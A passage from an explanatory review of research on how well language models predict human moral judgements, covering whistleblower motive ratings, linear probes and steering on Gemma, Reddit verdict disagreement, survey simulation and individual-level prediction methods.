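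When people comment on real disputes and cite the values behind their verdicts, their comments give a model more evidence about those values. UniMoral could provide a direct test of whether such evidence helps, because participants in its long version also explained their choices in writing. If models predicted the participants' principles much better after reading those explanations, the main difficulty would be missing evidence rather than poor moral understanding.

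## Attributing motives to a whistleblower

People also have to infer reasons from actions. If a teacher reports a student, her colleagues may attribute it to duty or to a grudge, and think better or worse of her as a result. Two studies from autumn 2026 use a story about a physician who learns of a colleague's fraud to test whether models attribute the same motives to him as people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* instead examined whether a witness would report a crime.

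### What people thought of the physician

Both studies compare models' answers with participants' published answers from the same German research project. Participants imagined working at a clinic where Dr Schmitt was billing a health insurer for services he hadn't provided. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, found out. Depending on the version, Bauer either told nobody or reported him to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

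Each participant read one version and rated twelve statements about Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements covered each of four motives: duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), concern for others ("wanted to help others"), self-interest ("wanted to benefit themselves") and intent to harm ("wanted to make others look bad"). Participants also rated Bauer on 16 traits, such as honesty and loyalty. The character rating is the average of these 16 ratings.

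One sample of 125 people read the story as a recent event in their own team. Another sample of 742 read it as something they had heard about later. These are the averages for the first sample:

| Whom Bauer told | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.37 | 3.24 | 3.80 | 2.06 | 2.70 |
| Compliance office | 5.62 | 3.38 | 2.44 | 1.98 | 4.34 |
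| Authorities | 5.03 | 3.53 | 3.01 | 2.50 | 4.05 |
| Newspaper | 4.08 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 3.38 |

People thought best of Bauer when he reported the fraud internally, and they suspected him of much more hostility when he went to the press. They did not see reporting as a sign of concern for others, perhaps because the victim was an insurance company.

### Similar verdicts, different motives

Wu and Dreher gave the story to five models in June 2026. Each model answered 200 times per version, with persona prompts that matched the age, gender and student status of the human sample. The prompts asked for the impression of an ordinary member of the public, so any mismatch with people's answers is an error in simulating them, not just a difference of moral opinion.

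The models' average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in the first sample and at 0.75 to 0.94 in the second. These correlations cover only four averages each, and the motive ratings differed much more. This table shows how the average ratings changed between silence and disclosure, with the three kinds of disclosure combined:

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
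|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Intent to harm | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

Disclosure didn't change people's ratings of concern for others, but it raised every model's ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Shrinking the models' ratings to correct for exaggeration wouldn't fix this, because the human effect is zero.

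Llama's small average increase combines two opposite changes. Compared with silence, it rated Bauer's concern for others much higher when he told the compliance office, but lower when he told the newspaper (3.04, compared with 3.77 for silence). People's ratings also fell when he told the newspaper. The other four models gave that version about 5 out of 6, so Llama, a small 2024 model, came closest to people on this point.

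People's ratings of intent to harm were 1.62 points higher for the newspaper version than for silence. Gemini's and Llama's ratings rose by about 1.1 points from lower baselines, while the other three models' ratings changed by less than 0.2.

Wu and Dreher also tested how ratings of intent to harm related to ratings of character. Among people who otherwise rated the same version similarly, those who rated intent to harm one point higher tended to rate character 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. For most models, a one-point increase in intent to harm went with a change in character rating of between −0.07 and +0.01 points. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini.

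This weaker link is less certain than the difference in average ratings. Many of the models' ratings were bunched at one end of the scale, which can distort estimates of the link. Gemini, for example, gave the maximum rating for duty every time Bauer told the compliance office or the authorities. When Wu and Dreher reduced the number of model answers to match the size of the human samples, the difference stayed significant in more than 99% of random draws for DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but in only 59% for GPT-4o.

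The models' ratings also changed little with the framing of the story. People in the second sample rated duty 0.34 points lower than those in the first, while no model's rating changed by more than 0.07. The two human samples differed in age and recruitment as well as in what they read, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the lower human rating.

### Newer models and answers in free text

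Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, repeated the ratings in October 2026 with four Claude models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did. They rated his self-interest up to 1.46 points lower and his intent to harm up to 1.71 points lower. Their ratings of duty were within 0.4 points of people's, except when Bauer went to the press, where they were higher. These models are much newer than most of those in Wu and Dreher's study, so the tendency to judge Bauer's motives more charitably than people do isn't confined to outdated models.

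Wu and Shi also tested Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model from 2026 with 12 billion parameters, and found a similar pattern. However, when Bauer stayed silent, Gemma's ratings of duty and concern for others were lower than people's.

Rating scales that name hostility don't show whether a model would mention it unprompted. Wu and Shi therefore used a related story in which an insurance employee, Stephan, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In the original research, 201 people had explained in their own words why he stayed silent or reported it. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then labelled the motives in all the answers without being told which came from people.

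Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people named a hostile motive, such as revenge or embarrassing the colleagues, compared with 0 to 1% of Gemma's completions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With a control sentence about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment, it was 0 to 7%. Gemma can therefore produce a hostile explanation, but it rarely does so without an explicit reason.

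Hostile explanations were also rare among people, with only four to eight in each group giving one. One model's answers vary less than people's, so Gemma's could be expected to include fewer. Gemma's answers were also cut off after the first sentence, which left less room for a second motive. The cutoff can't fully explain the gap, though. When Stephan reported internally, people and Gemma both gave about 1.7 motives per answer, yet 11.8% of people and none of Gemma's completions gave a hostile one.

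The other free-text percentages are less reliable. Gemma named duty in 35% of its answers about internal reporting, compared with 72.5% for people. Adding the irrelevant armchair sentence raised Gemma's share to 72%. When Stephan told the regulator, the same sentence lowered Gemma's share from 35% to 9%.

### How a linear probe works

A model might give low ratings for hostility because it doesn't infer any, or because training has discouraged it from accusing people of malice. Ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Wu and Shi examined Gemma's internals.

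A language model breaks text into short pieces and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, its internal state at a given piece of text is a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

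Here the h values are the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Researchers often prefer linear probes to more complex ones because a complex probe may find features that the model itself doesn't use (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021).

Wu and Shi built a probe for each motive in four steps:

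1. They wrote 70 everyday events in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. In one, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs has a dog, which the lease forbids. Tom believes in respecting rules, worries about the dog, wants the tenant's larger flat or wants to get the tenant into trouble.
2. They gave Gemma each text with a question about the person's motive and recorded the activation just before it answered.
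3. They trained the probe to give high scores to texts that stated its motive and low scores to the others, then tested it on events that it hadn't seen.
4. They gave Gemma the story about Bauer in the same way and calculated the probe's score.

To compare probe scores with ratings, Wu and Shi put both on a common scale. They treated intent to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others:

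reading = (score for the story − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive)

A reading of 1 means that the story's probe score matches the average for texts that state the motive, and 0 means that it matches the average for texts that state the opposite. Suppose texts about duty have an average probe score of 3 and texts about intent to harm an average of −2. A story with a score of 1 then has a duty reading of (1 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.6. The same formula converts Gemma's ratings. If the converted rating is above the probe reading, Gemma reports more of the motive than the probe detects. If it is below, Gemma may represent more of the motive than it reports.

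### What the probes found

Wu and Shi had registered their hypotheses before the main run and tested them on the two versions in which Bauer told the compliance office or the authorities:

| Motive | Compliance office: probe → rating | Authorities: probe → rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 → 1.18 | 0.66 → 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 → 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 → −0.15 | −0.15 → −0.17 |
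| Intent to harm | 0.10 → −0.02 | 0.16 → 0.01 |

The probes detected some duty and almost no concern for others, yet Gemma rated both highly. The probes detected little self-interest or intent to harm, and Gemma also rated both low. When Bauer went to the press, both measures of intent to harm rose to about half their level for texts that state such intent. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little malice in a whistleblower, and that its ratings overstate the virtue it represents.

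The evidence that Gemma doesn't hide malice is weaker than the evidence that it exaggerates virtue. Gemma's ratings of intent to harm were 0.12 and 0.15 below the probe readings, which is the direction that hiding would produce. Wu and Shi's 95% intervals included zero, but that doesn't prove there is no difference, and each estimate was at the very edge of its interval. Differences of this size equal roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on Gemma's rating scale, which is substantial because its ratings of intent to harm were only about 0.5 to 1 point below people's. The results are evidence against Gemma hiding a lot of malice, but it may still hide a little.

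The new run also provided less independent evidence than a repeat with new people would. It used 200 new personas per version, but the personas made little difference to the answers. The model, story and training texts were the same, so close agreement with the pilot was almost guaranteed.

### Do the probes detect motives?

A probe can do well for the wrong reasons, such as memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks that test for memorisation by giving words random labels. Wu and Shi instead kept only layers where the probe worked well on unseen events and where an irrelevant sentence, "Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon", hardly changed the reading. For intent to harm, the reading also had to be below 0.5 when a sentence denied the motive.

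They then added motives to the story to see whether the probes would detect them. When the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the probe reading for that motive rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only implied a grudge raised the probe reading by 0.24 and the converted rating by 0.20. The probe for intent to harm therefore seems to detect implied as well as stated hostility.

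The self-interest probe performed less well. When Wu and Shi made Bauer and Schmitt rivals for a position, the converted self-interest rating rose by 0.50, but the probe reading rose by only 0.03. Gemma evidently used the information about the rivalry, most of which the probe did not detect.

This failure also raises a doubt about the finding on virtue. The original story never states that Bauer cares about anyone, so any concern is implied. If the probe for concern also underestimates implied motives, Gemma's ratings will appear to overstate the concern it represents. A sentence about Bauer's patients raised the rating of concern by 0.27 and the probe reading by 0.13, so the probe detected some of the implied concern but may have missed the rest.

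The evidence on duty depends less on the probe. Gemma rated Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people in texts that stated duty outright, which is why the ratings in the table are above 1. But reporting medical fraud is a weightier obligation than reporting a dog, so people might also rate Bauer's sense of duty higher. Wu and Shi had three volunteers identify the motives in the training texts, and the volunteers chose the intended motive 98% of the time. No people rated those texts on the six-point scale, however, so Gemma's ratings can't be compared with human ones.

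A low reading also does not prove that information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Wu and Shi accept this limit and claim only that there is little malice in the form their probes can detect.

### Changing the ratings from inside

Even when a probe detects information, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Wu and Shi therefore changed the activations directly, a technique called steering, and checked whether the ratings followed:

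new activation = old activation + α × (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive)

With α at 1, the shift equals the whole difference between the two sets of training texts. Wu and Shi pushed self-interest and intent to harm up, and pushed duty and concern for others down, by subtracting the difference instead of adding it. In each case, they looked for the strength that brought Gemma's average rating closest to people's:

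| Motive | Gemma's rating minus people's, before steering | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | +0.37 | 0.90 |
| Concern for others | +0.53 | 0.27 |
| Self-interest | −0.89 | 0.92 |
| Intent to harm | −0.70 | 0.88 |

Three of the ratings changed smoothly as the strength increased. The duty rating hardly changed up to a strength of 0.8, then dropped steeply to 0.80 points below the human rating at a strength of 1.

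The shifts also affected other motives. Raising intent to harm brought self-interest close to the human level, but it increased the overestimate of concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points. No single shift reproduced all four human ratings. Because Wu and Shi chose each strength to match the human average, the match isn't evidence that steering made Gemma's judgments more human. A better test is whether the steered ratings differed between the four versions as people's did, and only the ratings for intent to harm came reasonably close.

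Steering shows that activations related to motives can influence the ratings, but it doesn't confirm that the probes found the features Gemma normally uses. Wu and Shi steered along the difference between average activations, which differs from the direction of the probe's weights. When they steered along the weights of the probe for intent to harm, moderate shifts had almost no effect and very large ones left Gemma unable to answer with a number.

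They argue that exaggerated virtue in a model's output could in principle be corrected, for example by calibrating it against human data, but that a weak internal signal for malice could not. This seems too pessimistic for predicting average ratings. Gemma's ratings of intent to harm were too low, but like people's they were highest when Bauer went to the press, so a researcher with some human data could adjust them. This would work less well for GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, whose ratings were nearly the same whether Bauer went to the press or stayed silent.

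### One kind of story, and no true motive

Both rating studies use the same story, and the free-text test uses a similar one, in which another employee learns of misconduct by colleagues. Nobody has yet shown that models attribute equally charitable motives to someone who breaks a promise or makes a large donation. The two rating studies share an author, Xiaoyan Wu, so they aren't independent replications. Wu received support from an Anthropic research programme for the second study, which reports that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

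Wu and Shi examined the internals of only one model, Gemma. The Claude models gave similar ratings, but their weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't check whether those ratings arise in the same way. Wu and Shi also couldn't determine whether Gemma's charitable ratings come from its chatbot training. They tested the version without that training, but its ratings barely distinguished texts with opposite motives, so the comparison was uninformative.

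The human ratings don't record real motives either, because Bauer is fictional and participants were guessing why he acted. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees, which found that moral concerns influenced decisions about reporting misconduct more than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards at work did. A model that attributes mostly good motives to whistleblowers may therefore describe them fairly but still predict their colleagues' opinions poorly.

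## Predicting how far people disagree

The whistleblower studies mostly compared average ratings, which don't show whether people agree about the whistleblower. Suppose 90 of 100 people would report a student who copied most of a thesis, but only 55 would if the student is the sole carer for a disabled relative. A model that always names the majority view would answer "report" in both cases and be right about the majority. But its answers don't show that 10 people disagree in the first case and 45 in the second.

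Comparing the predicted share of people who would report with the true share makes the difference visible:

| Prediction | Error in the 90/10 case | Error in the 55/45 case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the majority view | 10 points | 45 points |
| People split evenly | 40 points | 5 points |

Always predicting an even split is as crude as always naming the majority, but its error is one-ninth as large in the 55/45 case. To do well in both cases, a model has to predict which dilemmas divide people.

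### Real dilemmas with many verdicts

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this with posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where commenters decide whether the poster was at fault. They collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the verdicts that blamed or cleared the poster, dropping those that blamed everyone, blamed nobody or asked for more information.

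Russo and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each post without the forum's typical language. They asked the same model three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never labelled as forum posts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas are split almost equally into five bands by how much commenters agreed, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

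Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 judged whether the main actor's behaviour was morally acceptable and explained why. Each model answered as many times per dilemma as there were human verdicts. The measure is the gap between two shares:

distance = |share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable"|

These are the average distances at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words.

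| Source of the answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Panel of all ten models | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 |

Persona prompts didn't help. The distance was 0.29 with personas whose ages and genders were typical of the forum, and 0.27 with personas based on commenters' activity elsewhere on Reddit.

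Simple predictions do about as well as most of these models. Agreement averages roughly 75% over the five bands, so always predicting an even split would give a distance of about 0.25, and so would always predicting that everyone sides with the majority. Only the panel, o1 and o3-mini did better, by a small margin.

The models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the distance between them rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.3 for the panel, although predicting an even split would have been nearly perfect. In these cases, the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

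Some of the distance may come from the test. Commenters read the original post and decided whether its writer was at fault, while the models read a retelling and judged the "main actor". In one published example, a 16-year-old cashier doesn't know a shop rule, and her supervisor, who is also her sister, writes her up for it. The retelling doesn't identify which sister is the main actor, and a model that picks the wrong one will probably give the opposite verdict.

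### The values that people and models cite

Russo and colleagues also compared the explanations. They used a language model trained to recognise values in text, which found 3,783 different expressions. Automatic clustering and five human annotators reduced these to 60 values. The table shows how often some of them appeared, as a share of all mentions:

| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
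| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten most common values in each group | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for the models and the people on the forum. The models cited the popular values far more often than people did and rarely cited most of the other 50. People mentioned values such as inclusivity, convenience and communication relatively more often.

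The difference between people and models was smaller within a single dilemma. Russo and colleagues measured the variety of values mentioned using normalised entropy, which is 0 if every mention is of the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. Part of this gap may be because the prompt asked the models for a concise explanation, while commenters wrote freely.

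### Dynamic Moral Profiling

To get more varied answers, Russo and colleagues gave the model a different set of values each time it judged a dilemma. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations.
2. For each topic, estimate how common each value is, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate sets of shares that add up to 1. A setting called α controls how closely a topic follows the overall frequencies. Russo and colleagues set it to 10, which allows moderate differences.
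3. For a dilemma with 32 human verdicts, draw 32 value profiles from the distribution for its topic. A profile might give privacy a weight of 0.5, family 0.3 and honesty 0.2.
4. Put each profile into a separate prompt, with the instruction to judge entirely by those values, and ask for a verdict and an explanation.
5. Compare the share of "acceptable" answers with the human share.

The average distance fell from 0.22 for the panel to 0.08. For the dilemmas with the least agreement, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. Profiles built from the six moral foundations (with liberty as the sixth) brought no improvement, so the more specific values seem to matter. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%, but some of that drop was inevitable because the prompts supplied the values.

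A distance of 0.08 is remarkably small. Two random groups of 32 people from the same community would also differ by chance, and the expected difference for one dilemma is roughly

0.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / 32)

where p is the share who find the behaviour acceptable. This comes to 0.10 for a 55/45 split and averages about 0.08 over the five bands. The method therefore appears to predict Reddit's verdicts about as well as a second group of Reddit users would.

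That is surprising, because the profiles depend only on the topic. Two dilemmas about money get profiles from the same distribution, even if one divides people and the other doesn't, so any distinction between them has to come from the model. Russo and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of test dilemmas, and the human explanations behind the profiles come from the same dilemmas they used to score the method. Any one dilemma probably contributes little to its topic's profile, but a test on new dilemmas would show how much of the gain remains.

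### Uniform answers in earlier models

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu had noticed the lack of variety two years earlier, in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023). They gave text-davinci-003 the questions from 14 studies in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, and ran each study about 1,000 times at temperature 1. In six of the 14 studies, at least 99% of the answers to a central question were identical, so the planned analysis was impossible. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of opinion as if they had one right answer.

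One of the six studies was about the trolley problem. In all 1,030 runs, the model answered that it was impermissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, while 83% of the human participants gave that answer. The model's answers remained unanimous when the prompts described respondents of different ages, races, religions and levels of education. Its answers did vary on diverting the trolley, which it rated permissible in 36% of the runs.

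Some of the uniform answers depended on the order of the options. When asked about its politics, the model selected strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, but strongly liberal in 99.3% when Park and colleagues reversed the list, choosing the last option both times. It gave a company chairman "a lot of praise" for a helpful side effect of his decision in more than 99% of runs, but "no praise" in 96% after the reversal. Six of the nine uniform answers that Park and colleagues checked held when the order was reversed, including the one about pushing the man.

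Also in 2023, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues surveyed 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They presented each scenario in six versions, using three question styles and both orders of the two actions.

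Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear scenarios and were undecided in the ambiguous ones. But seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had firm preferences in the ambiguous scenarios too, with an average split of about 80/20 between the two actions. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between each pair. For example, all four chose not to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this similarity.

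MoralChoice doesn't record how a population would divide over its ambiguous scenarios, so it can't show whether a model's 80/20 split was wrong. An undecided model doesn't necessarily predict disagreement well. Some small OpenAI models looked undecided overall only because they gave confident but opposite answers to different wordings of the same question.

### Are newer models more varied?

Newer models still give uniform answers when people disagree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, with people on 2,262 dilemmas about social situations, such as whether a frightened manager should admit their fear to the team. Not all of these are moral dilemmas. Ten people answered each dilemma, and each model answered it 20 times.

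Where people were most divided, a model's answers agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Answers from ten models made by different companies still agreed at least 83% of the time. Even where at least eight in ten people agreed, some of the strongest models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases. For example, all ten people would check their finances before booking a trip in a five-minute sale, but Grok 4 advised booking it.

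The prompt in this study asked for a single recommendation, not a prediction of how people would divide. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. For models that had been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, the percentages they stated for each option were much more accurate than the probabilities they assigned to the answers internally.

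SimBench uses a chance-corrected score, with an even split as the chance level:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and most models scored below 20. On this scale, Russo and colleagues' panel would score roughly 12 and Dynamic Moral Profiling 68, though on different questions. Models did worse on the Moral Machine and on risky choices than on surveys of opinions. Larger models did better, but letting models reason for longer made almost no difference.

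Hu and colleagues also compared 13 raw models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. It disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two options. On more divided questions, the raw models did better. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that instruction tuning makes models better at following the task but also concentrates their answers on one option.

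Models' answers to large social surveys show the same compression. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a benchmark by Xie and colleagues in which 15 models' answers varied too little across seven surveys. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports a similar result for well-being, although the models largely preserved the differences between socioeconomic groups.

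### More randomness or better training

Raising the temperature can correct the spread of answers without reproducing the stable differences between people. If 100 simulated people each answer the 55/45 question at random, with a 55% chance of "report", the overall split will be about right. But if they are asked again ten days later, about half will give a different answer, while most real people will repeat theirs.

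Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found this problem in simulations of three US surveys, mainly about politics. With Qwen3.8-27B, common remedies such as higher temperature, longer backstories and instructions to avoid stereotypes left simulated people only 33% to 59% as consistent over time as real ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which they tested in October 2026, gave the least varied answers. In one survey, its answers varied 41% as much among supporters of the same party as people's did, compared with 91% for Qwen's, so a newer or stronger model isn't necessarily more varied. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions at once.

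Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person a fixed level of political interest, a set of values and some departures from their party's positions. They then adjusted the answers to match published totals from human samples. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs best reproduced how people's opinions on different issues are related, for both open-weight models on all three surveys. Their method only partly helped GPT-6.1 Sol. Dynamic Moral Profiling draws new profiles for every dilemma, so it doesn't simulate people who keep their values from one dilemma to the next.

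Another option is to train models on real answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers from three large surveys. They measured variety by the probability that two answers to the same question match. If people split 55/45 on a question, this probability is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. For a model that always gives the same answer, it is 1, about twice as high. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically had 1.6 to 2.9 times the human probability. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level on all three surveys.

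This measure ignores which answer is more popular. A model that predicts 45/55 where people split 55/45 gets a perfect result, so the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right distribution. Skobelev and colleagues prove that as a model's distribution approaches the human one, so does its variety. But fine-tuning requires answers from the population of interest, and their experiments don't show whether training on social surveys would help with moral dilemmas.

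### How far Reddit verdicts represent people

Reddit verdicts may not show how far people in general disagree. Commenters choose which posts to answer, and people with strong views may be more likely to do so. A 55/45 split among commenters could be 70/30 in the general population. Commenters also read only the poster's side, so their verdicts don't show what people would think after hearing from the other person. This doesn't make the test unfair, since the models get the same account.

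The verdicts also may not be independent, because commenters can read what others have written. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from the same forum. Participants gave a verdict and then answered again, in some cases after seeing what share of Reddit users agreed with them. Seeing this raised the proportion of judgments that weakened (the verdict changed or confidence fell) from 5.3% to 15.9%. It also made some people more confident, so it isn't clear whether reading other comments makes Reddit's verdicts more or less divided.

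The measured level of disagreement also depends on how researchers combine the forum's labels. Suppose 50 commenters clear the poster, 30 blame the poster and 20 blame everyone involved. Russo and colleagues would drop the last group and record 62.5% for "acceptable". Chen and colleagues would count that group as blaming the poster and get an even split.

The posts and their verdicts may also have been in the models' training data. Russo and colleagues' posts were newer than the training data of the GPT models at the time, and the retellings make them harder to recognise. Their filter is weaker protection, because a model can fail to identify a story's source and still have learned how people judged it. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) both used posts from January to March 2025 to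 reduce this risk, but models released in 2026 may have been trained on those too.

New dilemmas with verdicts from a representative sample would avoid most of these problems. Chen and colleagues' experiment already allows a partial check, because all participants gave their first verdict before seeing anyone else's. Comparing these verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, with Reddit's would show how much the forum's splits differ from those of people who didn't choose which posts to judge.

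## Predicting particular people and cultural groups

A model can correctly predict that 55 out of 100 people would report a student without identifying which 55. UniMoral's four cues about each person differed little in how much they helped models predict choices, and personas hardly changed Gemma's ratings of a whistleblower's motives. Those cues were short, but other researchers have let models search through a person's past verdicts or read a two-hour interview with them.

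### Learning from past verdicts

Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, tried to predict the verdicts of the eight most active commenters on r/AmITheAsshole. Each had left between 1,782 and 2,857 usable verdicts by June 2023. Their method, SOLAR, assumes that people weigh conflicting values against each other in a fairly consistent way. It works as follows:

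1. A language model lists the values that conflict in each post and infers from the person's comment which value they put first.
2. Clustering merges specific values into 111 general ones. For example, "prioritizing girlfriend's plan to cook together" becomes a concern for a partner's emotional needs.
3. For a new post, SOLAR identifies the conflicting values and retrieves the five most relevant examples from the person's history.
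4. GPT-4o receives these examples in a few-shot prompt and predicts whether the person would find the poster's behaviour acceptable.

Searching by values can find useful comments on other topics. A post about a wedding might match earlier comments about money or family relationships.

The scores below are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A post counts as controversial if fewer than 70% of commenters agreed on the verdict.

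| Examples given to GPT-4o | All posts | Controversial posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other users | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's comments on similar posts | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The same, with both verdicts represented | 77.4 | 57.5 |
| SOLAR | 78.1 | 60.6 |

Comments by other users contain no information about the person, so the first row is a useful baseline. SOLAR improved on it by 5.9 points overall and by 8.0 points on controversial posts, where knowing the individual should matter most. Almost half of the overall gain came from showing GPT-4o any five of the person's own comments, perhaps because they indicate how lenient that person is. Searching by values scored only 0.6 points higher than the best simpler search.

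Lee and Goldwasser also fine-tuned smaller models on each person's verdicts. The best scored 70.9 on all posts. But on controversial posts, RoBERTa, one of the fine-tuned models, scored 60.0, almost the same as SOLAR. GPT-4o's training data may have included these posts, which would raise all the scores in the table but wouldn't easily explain the differences between the rows.

### People who almost never say "unacceptable"

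Two of the eight commenters found the poster's behaviour unacceptable less than 8% of the time. A model that always predicted "acceptable" for them would be correct about 92% of the time and have a weighted F1 of about 89, but it would never identify what makes a lenient person condemn someone. Macro F1 reflects this failure because it gives both labels equal weight. The F1 for "unacceptable" would be 0, so the average would be only 48.

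The fine-tuned models scored between 47.8 and 59.3 on these two people, so some had learned little more than to predict the usual verdict. SOLAR scored 73.1, but using five random comments by the same person worked just as well (73.3), and using the search that included both verdicts worked slightly better (74.4). That search is designed to find exceptions. If someone condemned the posters in the five most similar cases about not paying for a daughter's wedding, the search also retrieves a case in which that person accepted the refusal, for instance because the daughter had cancelled a previous wedding.

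These differences are too small to rank the methods. The two people gave only 269 "unacceptable" verdicts between them, and the test set contained 30% of each person's verdicts, so the F1 for that class depends on about 80 cases. The eight people are also an unusual group, since each judged around 2,000 strangers' disputes and few people leave such a long record of moral verdicts.

### Centaur and choices in experiments

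In psychology experiments, people often make many choices in a row, so a model can use the earlier ones to predict the next. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained their model on this task with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They used 90% of the participants in each experiment for training and tested the model on the rest. Their score depends on how much probability the model gave to each choice that a person made:

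negative log-likelihood = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability given to the actual choice)

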